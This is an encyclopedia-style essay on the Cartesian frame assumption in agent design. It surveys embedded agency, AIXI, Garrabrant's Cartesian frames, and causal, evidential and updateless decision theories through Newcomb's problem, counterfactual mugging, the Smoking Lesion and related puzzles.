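# The Cartesian frame assumption in agent design

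## What it means to stand outside an agent's world

The Cartesian frame assumption is that the world is already split into an agent and an environment, which affect each other only through the agent's observations and actions. Most formal theories of rational choice start from this assumption, as does most work on designing agents. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal, or a chess program. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

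The Cartesian frame assumption is nearly true for an agent's designer. A programmer can set one program to a task, see how it does, and then try another. But the program itself is part of the world it reasons about, acts once, and cannot watch how things would have gone with a different program in its place. Much of the trouble in decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and agent foundations, a smaller field that asks what an agent is, comes from taking advice that makes sense for the designer and applying it to the agent. "Designer" here means whatever fixes an agent's makeup before it acts, including natural selection or a training process that adjusts a machine until it scores well.

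### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold every game he might be playing in his head in full, but he doesn't know which one is running. Once he knows that, he can work out what any sequence of presses will produce. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect him.

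Emmy has no controller. She lives in the world she is trying to improve, and Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which this changes her situation:

- She has no well-defined channels for input and output. Her environment contains her, so there is no function for her to feed choices into, and the action she takes is one more fact about that environment.
- She is smaller than her environment. She cannot store one accurate, detailed model of it, let alone a model of every way it might be.
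- She can reason about herself and improve herself, which means she has to worry about whether an "improvement" will leave her with the goals she started with.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Parts change and break, and some of them may start to work against the whole, as when a piece of her thinking that handles a subgoal pursues it at the expense of everything else.

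These overlap. For example, an environment much larger than Emmy may well contain copies of her. If it does, she no longer has a clean output channel, because her decisions are also reflected in what the copies do.

Choice is the hardest idea to carry over from Alexei to Emmy. For Alexei, the best action is the input that scores highest when he tries each one on the function in his head. Emmy will perform exactly one action, and the world in which the others never happen includes her and her reasons. "Emmy is the universe poking itself," Demski and Garrabrant write, and they say that nobody knows how to formalise choice for something in that position.

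The line between agent and environment is the *Cartesian boundary*, and only observations and actions cross it. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes the usual formal version, in which the agent and the environment are separate Turing machines (idealised computers) that read each other's output. Human beings don't have such a boundary, since a mushroom can change how a person thinks, and an anvil that lands on someone's head destroys the observer instead of just giving them an unpleasant observation. A *dualistic* agent is one that a theory models as standing outside its environment, as Alexei does. An *embedded* agent, like Emmy, is part of its environment, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations.

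Theorists differ in how literally they take "part of". Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, go a long way: in their framework the environment doesn't merely modify the agent, it computes the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) has a similar construction, in which the environment is a universal computer, able to simulate any algorithm, and its changes of state carry out each step of the agent's own algorithm. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call the dualistic sort of agent "decoupled". They replace the environment with a "universe" that includes the agent's policy, so that their agents predict their own actions along with everything else. (The word "Cartesian" has another current use, in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), for the boundary that engineers build between a language model and the software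 around it. That is a boundary inside one system and a separate matter.)

### AIXI, or Alexei as a formula

The standard dualistic agent in the theoretical literature is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. To choose its next action, it considers every computer program that could be producing what it receives. It discards programs that disagree with the history so far and weights the rest by length, halving the weight for each extra bit, so simple explanations count most. AIXI then looks ahead to a fixed horizon. For each possible action, it averages over the observations and rewards that the remaining programs predict, assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Because later rewards count too, AIXI may choose an action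 mainly to find out which program is running.

AIXI is in exactly Alexei's position, since it considers every possible game and is uncertain only about which one it is in. No computer could run AIXI, because it is uncomputable. The environments it considers are all computable, so AIXI does not appear in any of them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They also compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him.

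Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as both a foil and a standard. They feel that it lets them really understand Alexei, and they would like a theory that did as much for Emmy. They don't object to AIXI being an idealisation, but to the fact that it behaves well by being far bigger than the world it has to learn about. They argue that an embedded agent can't get by on an approximation of that approach, because some of the problems it faces are different in kind.

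### One division among many

If the boundary between agent and environment is not already there, somebody has to draw it. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a formalism for doing so. Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of options for the environment, and · is a function from A × E to W. For any a in A and e in E, a · e is the world that results from the two options together. When there are few options, the frame can be written as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a world in every cell.

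*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives the example of an agent that either carries an umbrella or doesn't, in an environment where it either rains or shines. The agent's options are the rows of a table and the weather conditions are the columns, which gives four possible worlds. If the agent can see the weather before deciding, the worlds stay the same, but the table grows to four rows, each of which is a policy: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, carry it only in rain, or carry it only in sun. Garrabrant also adds a column in which a meteor strikes the earth before the agent is born. Every row gives the same world in that column, so the agent's choice makes no difference there.

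Many frames can apply to the same set of worlds. A corporation can be the agent, with its market as the environment. If its sales department is the agent instead, the finance department's choices become part of the environment. A single personal assistant can also be the agent. All three frames describe the same events. In Garrabrant's account, the split between agent and environment is a way of carving up the world, "rather than being a basic feature of the world".

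The Cartesian frame *assumption* is that one division of the world into agent and environment is given and no other needs considering. Garrabrant's formalism, despite its similar name, is a tool for switching between divisions, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* lists the single given division among the faults of older models. The formalism does keep part of the outside view, since it takes as basic that the agent can freely choose any of its rows, and it doesn't specify which row the agent will or should choose. So it can express the difference between a designer's frame and an agent's, but it doesn't determine which of the two an agent inside the world should use.

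### Newcomb's problem from both sides

The best-known case in which the difference affects an agent's payoff is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

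For example, we can assume that the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs, and first draw the problem for someone who decides, before the forecast, what sort of agent will face the boxes.

| The designer installs | Result |
|---|---|
| an agent that takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| an agent that takes both boxes | $1,000 |

Now draw it for the agent, once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty.

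| The agent takes | Box is full | Box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the designer's table, the one-boxer gets $999,000 more than the two-boxer. In the agent's table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each column, so the agent doesn't need to know which column it is in. Both tables are correct, but no agent a designer could install will ever get two of the four results in the agent's table, $0 and $1,001,000, because the predictor never errs. The table includes them because the money is already in place when the agent chooses, and either act is open to it. Much of the argument over Newcomb's problem is about whether results that never occur should affect the choice.

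In Garrabrant's terms, a property of the world is *controllable* in a frame if one row guarantees it and another rules it out, whatever the environment does. In the designer's table, the property "the opaque box is full" is controllable, since installing a one-boxer guarantees it and installing a two-boxer rules it out. In the agent's table, each row contains a world where the box is full and a world where it is empty, so the agent has no control over the contents. The boxes and the money are the same in both tables, so this difference comes only from where the frame is drawn.

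Garrabrant also proves that, as long as the environment has at least one option, nothing can be both controllable and observable in the same frame, where "observable" means that the agent can make its choice depend on it. Suppose an agent could control whether the box is full and could also base its choice on whether it is full. Then it could adopt the rule "ensure that the box is empty if it is full, and full if it is empty", and no world fits that rule. So once an agent can look into the box and decide based on what it finds, it can no longer be described by a frame in which it controls the contents.

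The designer would still prefer an agent that takes one box if the predictor were imperfect. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) suppose a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. If the predictor predicts both kinds of agent equally well, one-boxers average more at any accuracy above 50.05 percent. Schmidtz and Wright also show that the agent's choice can depend on how its own decision table is drawn. If the columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", taking one box pays $1,000,000 or $0, taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither choice is better in both columns. An agent who reasons from this table and trusts the predictor will take one box. Schmidtz and Wright think the redrawn table is misleading for an agent who knows that its act has no influence on the contents,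 and that such an agent should take both.

But their alternative changes only the columns, whereas the designer changes the rows. Each row in the designer's table stands for a makeup that is in place before the forecast and affects it. So even someone who thinks only causes matter has no reason to object to the designer's table.

### Three ways to choose

Decision theorists have turned the two sides of the problem into rival rules. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Taking the second box doesn't change what is in the opaque one. So if q is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the causal agent takes both.

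Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had done. If the predictor is perfect, learning that it had taken one box would mean the agent gets $1 million, while learning that it had taken both would mean it gets $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, without supposing that its act put the money there.

Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. In Newcomb's problem that policy is to take one box, so UDT and EDT agree. They disagree when the agent learns something before acting, as in a card game from Demski and Garrabrant. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by answering honestly, and he understands how Alice thinks.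 If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob answers zero and she loses nothing, so an agent under CDT or EDT shows it. But if she always shows her low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. She then loses a dollar on every high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob answers one half and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore hides her low card, because that policy had the smaller expected loss before the draw.

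Both examples are *Newcomb-like problems*, in which part of the environment depends on how the agent decides, and not only on the act itself, because something predicts or copies the agent. The predictor can be as ordinary as Bob, and some of these problems have no predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike as Newcomb-like, because each person's choice is good evidence of the other's although neither choice can influence the other.

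The usual complaint against CDT is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal theorists answer that Newcomb's problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality. Some also grant that a rational person would prepare for it by cultivating a disposition to take one box, though they still consider the act itself irrational. This comes close to accepting both tables. A causal theorist building an agent for Newcomb's problem before the forecast is made would build a one-boxer, because at that stage the choice of agent causes the forecast. The remaining disagreement is over which table the agent should use when it is standing in front of the boxes.

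### Actions, policies and agents

Wyeth has proposed sorting theories of rationality by what they evaluate. An *action theory* evaluates actions, ignoring the decision maker's internals and treating them as separate from the rest of the universe. Wyeth puts CDT and AIXI in this category. A *policy theory* evaluates policies that may leak, so that something like Newcomb's predictor can respond to the policy itself as well as to the resulting actions. UDT is a policy theory, and EDT can be either an action theory or a policy theory, depending on how one extends it to a series of choices. An *agent theory* evaluates which agent would be best to build as a physical thing, taking its running time and hardware into account. Wyeth remarks that the best thing to build may not be intelligent at all, and may be a boat if a flood is coming.

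Wyeth thinks of these three levels as distinct fields. On that view, some of the disagreement between CDT and UDT disappears, since CDT is an answer about acts and UDT is an answer about policies. In *coherent care*, Demski (2026) distinguishes three stances (giving advice to an agent, designing one, and studying one as a natural object) and matches them "very roughly" to Wyeth's levels, but treats them as three views of a single subject. He argues that the designer's stance, on which a decision problem takes a whole decision procedure as input and returns what happens, gives the better test of a theory. If he is right, the two tables for Newcomb's problem are in competition after all.

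Separating the question about actions from the questions about policies and agents helps to state the critique of the Cartesian frame assumption. Programmers, natural selection and machine training all work on the questions about policies and agents from outside the agent. A programmer compares programs, natural selection favors variants of an animal that leave more offspring, and a training process runs a system, scores it and adjusts it. By the time the agent acts, this comparison is over or is happening where the agent can't see it. The agent faces the question about actions from inside, with one makeup and one world. According to the critique, theories of rational choice tend to answer this question with materials available only from outside.

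Demski and Garrabrant seldom find it hard to say what an agent ought to do in a given puzzle, and they suspect this is because the puzzle's writer is outside it. The writer describes a situation, supplies an agent, and tries a different agent if the first does badly. To do that, the writer must already have divided the universe into an agent and an environment with a place for the agent, which they call "most of the work". The agent can't use this division because it can't observe how the world depends on its actions. Demski and Garrabrant don't conclude that talk of alternatives is empty, since people do manage to pick the larger sum of money, and something in how they do it still needs explaining.

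*Designing Agents*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, warns readers to keep the designer's knowledge separate from the agent's. A designer may work hard to make a thermostat switch at exactly the right temperatures, but the thermostat then has almost nothing to compute. A robot that paints the same car parts all day will do it perfectly but will not detect a different part if one arrives. In both cases, the good performance reflects the designer's knowledge. The wider difficulty of relating designer, agent and environment is known in robotics and cognitive science as the frame-of-reference problem, the term used in the textbook *Understanding Intelligence*. The problem arises whenever someone infers what an agent itself knows from its success.

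The most radical version of the critique is also one of the earliest. Tash's *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* (1994) considers agents with too little computing power to do what decision theory requires, such as a speed-chess player who knows the opposing program completely but has no time to calculate the best reply. One remedy, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had proposed in 1991, is to look for the program that plays best among those the machine can run, instead of requiring the agent to calculate the ideal move. Tash points out that this makes the designer, rather than the agent, the one who chooses rationally. The agent just runs its algorithm, and "choice" may not be a natural word for what it does. The computational problem also remains, because finding the best speed-chess program for a given machine can be as intractable as finding the best strategy.

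An agent might contain its own designer if, as in a program Tash considers, an upper part decided which calculations a lower part should perform. The upper part can't try every calculation to see which are worth doing, because that would take all the work the agent was trying to save. It has to rely on a simplified picture of the calculations, which either a designer supplied or a still higher part has to choose. From this Tash concludes that rationality is a relation between an agent and an external designer, and that neither can apply the notion to itself. This conclusion seems stronger than the argument supports. The regress rules out an agent that checks all of its own reasoning, but an agent might still check some of it while leaving certain assumptions alone for the time being. The argument does apply to the designer too, because to ask whether a programmer spent the available effort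 well is to treat the programmer as an agent with unexamined background assumptions, and to judge the result from outside the programmer's position.

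## Judging a decision procedure by placing it in problems

Demski's *coherent care* tests theories of choice by trying out whole agents, as designers do. The test depends on knowing what it means to put an agent into a problem, which is difficult because certain agents can't be placed in some well-known problems at all.

### Advising an agent and designing one

Someone who takes the *advice stance* pictures a person at one moment of choice and asks what that person should do. The person has a subjective state, made up of beliefs and values, and a set of actions to choose from. Demski calls the state and the actions together a *decision-point*. Theories differ on what belongs in the state. EDT needs only probabilities and utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is), while CDT also needs information about what would cause what. Many decision theorists would say the decision-point is the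 whole problem, and they look for the theory that gives the best advice at the widest range of decision-points.

On the *design stance*, the thing under test is a *decision procedure*, a function from decision-points to actions. If D is the set of decision-points and A is the set of actions, a procedure f has the type

f : D → A

A *decision problem* takes the whole procedure as its input and returns a utility and a world. With ℝ for the real numbers and W for the set of possible worlds, a problem P has the type

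P : (D → A) → ℝ × W

The functions f and P may both involve chance, so the designer runs f through P and calculates the expected utility. The world is a record of what happened, including the agent's actions. Roughly, a good procedure gets high expected utility on a broad range of problems.

P can use f only by calling it with a decision-point and getting back an action. It can't read f's source code. It may call f many times, including for situations that never come about, as when a predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw a certain thing. Two procedures that choose the same action at every decision-point will therefore always score the same, even if they differ in running time or hardware, which Wyeth assigns to agent theory. So the design stance keeps a Cartesian boundary around the procedure, with decision-points going in and actions coming out, but it drops the assumption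 that the environment receives an action only when the agent takes it.

### Transparent Newcomb

In Demski's first example, Omega, a powerful and honest being that predicts others' actions extremely well, presents an agent with two transparent boxes. The small box always contains money. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one behind. The agent sees that the large box is full and may take both boxes or only the large one.

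A CDT or EDT agent takes both boxes. It can already see what is in the large box, so taking the small one neither changes the contents nor provides new evidence about them. A UDT agent leaves the small box, because agents with that policy find the large one full. Suppose the small box holds $1,000, a full large box holds $1,000,000, and Omega never errs. There are four policies.

| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | What the agent sees | Result |
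|---|---|---|---|
| leave the small box | leave the small box | full | $1,000,000 |
| leave the small box | take the small box | full | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take the small box | empty | $1,000 |
| take both | leave the small box | empty | $0 |

Agents that use CDT or EDT are in the third row. They would take both boxes if they saw the large one full, so they never see it full.

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) gives the usual version of the problem, which differs slightly from this one. A demon puts a million in the right-hand box if she predicts that the participant will take only that box. Her rule doesn't specify what the participant sees when making the predicted choice, and no correct prediction exists for an agent in the fourth row. If she fills the box, the agent takes both, and if she leaves it empty, the agent takes only the empty box. Demski's Omega avoids this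 difficulty by checking a single hypothetical case.

As a commenter on the essay noticed, the change also means that an agent who sees an *empty* large box should take the small one, because Omega's rule does not depend on what the agent does in that case. The commenter was objecting to a version of the example in which an agent following UDT still leaves the small box. The commenter is right. In the first two rows of the table the second column makes no difference, and in the last two rows taking the small box is worth $1,000. Demski's discussion still describes an empty box in places, and he remarks in a note that Omega could check the full case, the empty case or both without much changing. But the policy a designer should choose depends on which case Omega checks. If Omega checked only the empty case, the best policy would be to leave the small box when the large one is empty and take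 both when it is full, which would earn $1,001,000.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents a problem in which the conflict between act and policy is sharper. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement after the toss, when Omega reports that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. The agent knows that Omega is honest, and Omega will never come back.

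As a decision problem in Demski's sense, this is short. P tosses the coin and then calls f at the same decision-point either way, the one at which Omega has announced tails and asked for $100. On tails, the call is real and the agent loses $100 if f returns "pay". On heads, the call takes place only in Omega's prediction, and the agent receives $10,000 if f returns "pay". A payer's expected gain is therefore

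½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent that refuses gets $0 in both cases, so the designer wants an agent that pays. A UDT agent pays, but CDT and EDT agents refuse because they know that the coin landed tails and that paying will bring them nothing. Nesov asks whether giving up the money for a benefit that exists only in a world that didn't happen counts as winning. Someone who takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem can expect to get a million dollars, but an agent that pays Omega knows it will lose $100.

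### Calibration

A decision problem specifies what the agent believes, and those beliefs may become false once a particular agent is placed in it. Demski thinks it is deeply unfair to describe a situation to an agent incorrectly and then criticise its answer. He calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the agent's expectations match what happens when that procedure runs. The same problem can be calibrated for one procedure and not another. He gives two definitions of calibration.

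The first is *observation calibration*. Each call to the procedure comes with an observation, such as "the large box is full", and the agent has no memory of earlier calls. Let Pr be the true probability distribution over worlds once f is in the problem. After observing o, the agent's probability for every event X must equal Pr(X | o), and its estimates of utility must be correct in the same way. These requirements apply only when Pr(o) > 0.

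Transparent Newcomb meets this condition for any procedure. If an agent would leave the small box, the large box is full whenever the agent sees it full. If an agent would take both, the large box is never full, so the agent has zero probability of seeing it full, and Omega may use that observation in a prediction. Counterfactual mugging also meets the condition, because an agent that hears "tails" from the real Omega is right to believe it, and on heads Omega only works out what the agent would do if it heard "tails".

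The second definition, *subjective-state calibration*, replaces the observation with the agent's whole belief state. Whenever a belief state occurs in a run, even if only in a predictor's imagination, its probabilities must match the true distribution over the runs in which it occurs. Transparent Newcomb, as described, fails this test for an agent that takes both boxes, because Omega's prediction involves a state in which the agent is sure the large box is full when it is actually empty. Demski repairs the problem by having the agent believe only that the box *appears* full, so the agent must allow that it may exist only in Omega's imagination.

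This repair changes what a causal agent does. Suppose the agent gives probability q to being the imagined agent and cares about the money that the real one collects. If it is imagined, leaving the small box causes Omega to fill the large one, which is worth $999,000 more to the real agent. If it is real, leaving the small box costs $1,000. Leaving the small box is therefore better whenever q is greater than 0.1 percent. A similar argument can lead a causal agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. The right value of q is a question for anthropics, which studies how to reason about which of several observers one is. Demski considers it a drawback that his second definition has to take a position on this question.

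Demski leans towards the first definition because it seems more general. Nearly every problem that is calibrated in the second sense can be reinterpreted as calibrated in the first, while the reverse seems to require limits on what a predictor may imagine. If one accepts the more general class and judges procedures by their average utility, UDT is optimal, as long as the agent brings its own prior, the probabilities it had before any observation. But generality is a doubtful reason to prefer the first definition, because the extra problems it allows are those where a predictor consults an agent with a false belief, and the original complaint was about false beliefs. A causal theorist can say that an agent told that the box is full, when it is empty, has also been given the wrong problem. Demski thinks that both definitions capture something, and he could imagine coming to see them as equally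 expressive.

Observation calibration is also a problem for EDT. It requires the agent to give probability zero to any act it won't perform, but EDT evaluates an act by conditioning on it, which is undefined when the act has probability zero. Demski suggests either exempting the agent's own acts from the requirement or giving the agent a "trembling hand", so that it takes every action with some tiny probability.

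### The Smoking Lesion

Calibration was meant to explain what is wrong with another old example, the Smoking Lesion, in which smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. The agent prefers to smoke whether or not it will get cancer. CDT tells it to smoke, since smoking does no harm. EDT is often said to forbid smoking, because taking it up would be evidence that the agent will get cancer.

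Suppose for illustration that half of all people have the lesion and that, according to the story, so do 90 percent of smokers. A causal agent run many times in this problem smokes every time, with or without the lesion. It therefore has the lesion in only half of the runs in which it smokes, and the 90 percent figure is false for this agent. A causal agent that knows how it chooses must disbelieve the statistics if it thinks everyone else chooses the same way, or otherwise conclude that they don't apply to it. Either way, the problem as described can't be set up for this agent.

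The correlation could survive if the lesion worked through the agent's desires. People with the lesion would then feel a stronger urge to smoke, so they would be at a different decision-point from people without it. An agent that notices its urge already has evidence of the lesion, and finding itself smoking gives it no further evidence. This is the "tickle defence" of EDT, and if it works, evidential agents smoke too. Huttegger has studied models of how an agent's beliefs change as it deliberates, and argues that introspection can make EDT agree with CDT more often than philosophers had thought, though not always.

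One commenter on Demski's essay had the opposite intuition about which problem is defective. The commenter argued that an imperfect correlation between lesion and smoking leaves an agent room to resist its urge, whereas a perfect predictor leaves no room for taking both boxes. The second claim depends on the predictor being perfect, but Demski notes that Omega could be fallible and fill the large box with a probability equal to its confidence that the agent will leave the small one. An agent that takes both will then sometimes find the large box full.

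Demski argues that a problem that isn't calibrated for a decision procedure can't count against that procedure. He thinks the failure to fit is usually a good sign, since it means the agent can't get into that sort of trouble, though in some cases it may reflect badly on the procedure. This rule is easy to confuse with a looser one that Barnett considers in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, which sets a problem aside because it would never come up in practice. Barnett argues that someone deciding which theory to program into a machine may do this, but someone looking for the ideal theory of rationality may not. Demski sets the Smoking Lesion aside because no world exists in which a self-aware causal agent faces it as described, which is a stronger reason than rarity.

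The philosopher David Lewis, one of the main defenders of CDT, granted in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) that the tickle defence shows Newcomb problems can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also serve agents who are only partly rational and don't know themselves well. Demski sees this as an adviser's attitude, because an adviser has to take people as they are, while a designer doesn't put in flaws on purpose. He adds that even an agent that can't look inside itself ought to learn from watching what it does. That seems right for an agent with a long history of similar choices, but less convincing for one that faces a strange problem once. Demski concedes that calibration is an idealisation, and would replace it with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

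### Riches and irrationality

Even if the designer is right that payers and one-boxers do better on average, a causal theorist can still deny that they choose well. The title of Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) comes from the taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers. Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million dollars. By the time they chose, there was no million to be had, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had likewise concluded that someone who predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich.

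Lewis then asks whether one-boxers have to accept this moral, and to his regret he finds that they don't. He tries to turn the tables on them by imagining a predictor who leaves a million only for people about to do whatever is irrational by *evidential* standards. By those standards, taking one box is better if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, since the other box holds a thousandth of a million. There are three cases:

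- If taking one box is the irrational act, the predictor rewards it. The million is then almost certain for one-boxers, which makes taking one box rational.
- If taking both is the irrational act, the predictor rewards that. Taking both is then rational.
- If neither act is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so taking one is irrational after all.

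Each case contradicts itself, so no such predictor is possible. Someone who chooses by evidential standards can't expect the irrational act to make them richer, because that expectation would make the act rational. The causal theorist can consistently say that the predictor rewards irrationality, and the evidential theorist can consistently deny it, which Lewis calls a standoff. In *Richness and rationality*, Bales (2018) also argues that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow describes a one-boxer, Erica, who admits that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes, but thinks she chose well and still asks her two-boxing friend why the friend isn't rich.

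Lewis also argues that anyone who is still deliberating isn't yet sure what they will do, so they must be unsure about their beliefs, their values, or the standard they will follow. He is answering an objection to the first case of his proof, which imagines an agent already certain that it will do the rational thing, so that its probability of taking one box is zero. If Lewis is right, an agent with perfectly calibrated beliefs about its own next act has nothing left to decide. Demski can avoid this difficulty by leaving the agent's own acts out of the calibration requirement, as he proposes for EDT, though the agent then knows a little less about itself than the first definition required.

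### Right acts and right dispositions

Perhaps the two sides are evaluating different things. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) points out that moral philosophers evaluate characters, motives and rules as well as acts, and that a theory has to specify which it evaluates. He is criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its algorithm produced one output or another. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT gets more utility than its rivals, but MacAskill finds it unclear whether they are evaluating acts, agents or procedures.

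He also separates a standard of success from a method for meeting it. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but someone who wants to win should rely on rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, a causal theorist can hold that an act is right if it has the best effects and that the best kind of person to be is one who doesn't choose acts that way. MacAskill calls a theory like this, which evaluates everything by its effects, a global version of CDT. On that view, if two people are likely to act alike in a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect while the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Demski reports from conversation that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds a similar position, which is close to Wyeth's separation of action theory from policy theory.

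The drawback of refusing that separation is clearest in MacAskill's Bomb case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. Nobody else is alive, and the agent will never face a predictor again. Under FDT, the agent takes Left. MacAskill thinks this refutes the theory, since an agent who knows exactly what each act will cause should choose the one with the best result.

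A designer's calculation still favours an agent that takes Left, provided that the simulation saw the same note. That agent saves $100 in all but one run in 10²⁴, so the designer should build it unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. But MacAskill's objection is about what the person in Bomb should do, and that person is in the one exceptional run and can see the bomb. The average over runs doesn't settle this, so a defender of taking Left must explain why the average should guide someone who knows they are the exception.

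One possible link between the two questions is commitment. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz agrees that anyone who knows about Newcomb's problem in advance, and can bind themselves before the prediction to take one box, should do so. Binding makes the later self an automaton that is certain to carry out the plan. On Schwarz's view, this automaton takes one box without *deciding* to, because it no longer weighs anything. So a rational agent might end up taking one box, but no agent can rationally decide to when the time comes to choose.

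Schwarz reports that Wolfgang Spohn has gone further and endorsed binding oneself to take one box even without knowing whether the problem will ever come up. If that is a good idea, an agent might as well bind itself always to choose like the agents who do well. It could then make those choices deliberately, by asking what successful agents are disposed to do. Schwarz notes that several non-standard theories, including FDT, work this way. But the automaton is then deliberating again, which makes Schwarz's distinction between executing a plan and making a decision hard to apply. Demski's sense of "procedure" doesn't help draw the distinction, because two agents with the same outputs count as the same procedure whether or not they deliberate.

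### Greene's experiments

Judging a decision theory by its success requires specifying whose success counts and from what point in time. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares the decision theorist to a pharmacologist, who varies a drug and observes the effect on a disease. The decision theorist varies something about a decision and observes how well things turn out, using thought experiments instead of trials. Greene takes encouragement from the economist Thomas Schelling, who judged rules by their results. Suppose two players win a prize if they both say "heads" or both say "tails". Under standard game theory, they choose at random and can expect to match half the time. Real players mostly say "heads" and match more often.

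On Greene's account, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about the independent variable, the thing the experimenter changes. Changing the act gives the agent's table, which favours taking both boxes, while changing the agent's decision theory gives the designer's table, which favours taking one. Both experiments are about causes, so someone can favour taking one box and still accept CDT's idea that only effects matter.

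Greene handles the problem of false beliefs much as Demski does. A decision problem usually describes what an agent believes, so Greene constructs an "experimental resolution", a situation in which those beliefs match the real chances. Greene also requires that the agent have unlimited power to think and that nobody reward or punish it for the theory it uses, as opposed to what it does or would do. We learn nothing about CDT from a demon who kills everyone who follows it, just as we learn nothing about a flu treatment by poisoning the patients who receive it. Demski bans reading source code for a similar reason.

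The two methods treat the Smoking Lesion differently, though. Greene keeps the agent's belief that neither its act nor its theory influences the lesion, lets the lesion arise independently in some fraction of the population, and finds that refraining only loses the pleasure of smoking. Demski thinks this problem can't be set up for a causal agent. Greene reaches a verdict on it by keeping the causal part of the story and dropping the correlation.

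Greene also rejects the "rewards irrationality" reply, at least as a complaint. The predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whoever does it and for whatever reason, and a predictor who rewarded irrationality as such would pose a different problem. So people who judge rationality by acts should admit, without complaint, that rational agents end up poorer. That seems fair, and it makes Lewis's reply less consoling, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because Lewis can grant that the reward goes to one-boxing and still consider one-boxing irrational.

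The experiment also needs a starting point. Greene begins it at the moment when an agent can adopt a decision theory, and considers three earlier proposals that look back from the act to some better vantage point:

- David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. He didn't specify the time. Before the prediction, the best plan is to take one box, and after it the best plan is to take both.
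- Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps to plans that it actually resolved on. It does well if it knows about the prediction beforehand, but someone who first hears of it when the boxes are on the table has made no resolution and takes both.
- Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" agent follows the strategy it would have chosen from its initial credences, before it had any evidence. If the strategy is judged by its effects, the agent has to guess, with no evidence at all, whether it is located before or after the prediction. In the standard problem, it takes both boxes if it thinks the chance of being before is under 0.1 percent.

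Greene thinks all three are moving in the right direction but none is fully satisfactory. He suspects that no theory does best on every suitable problem.

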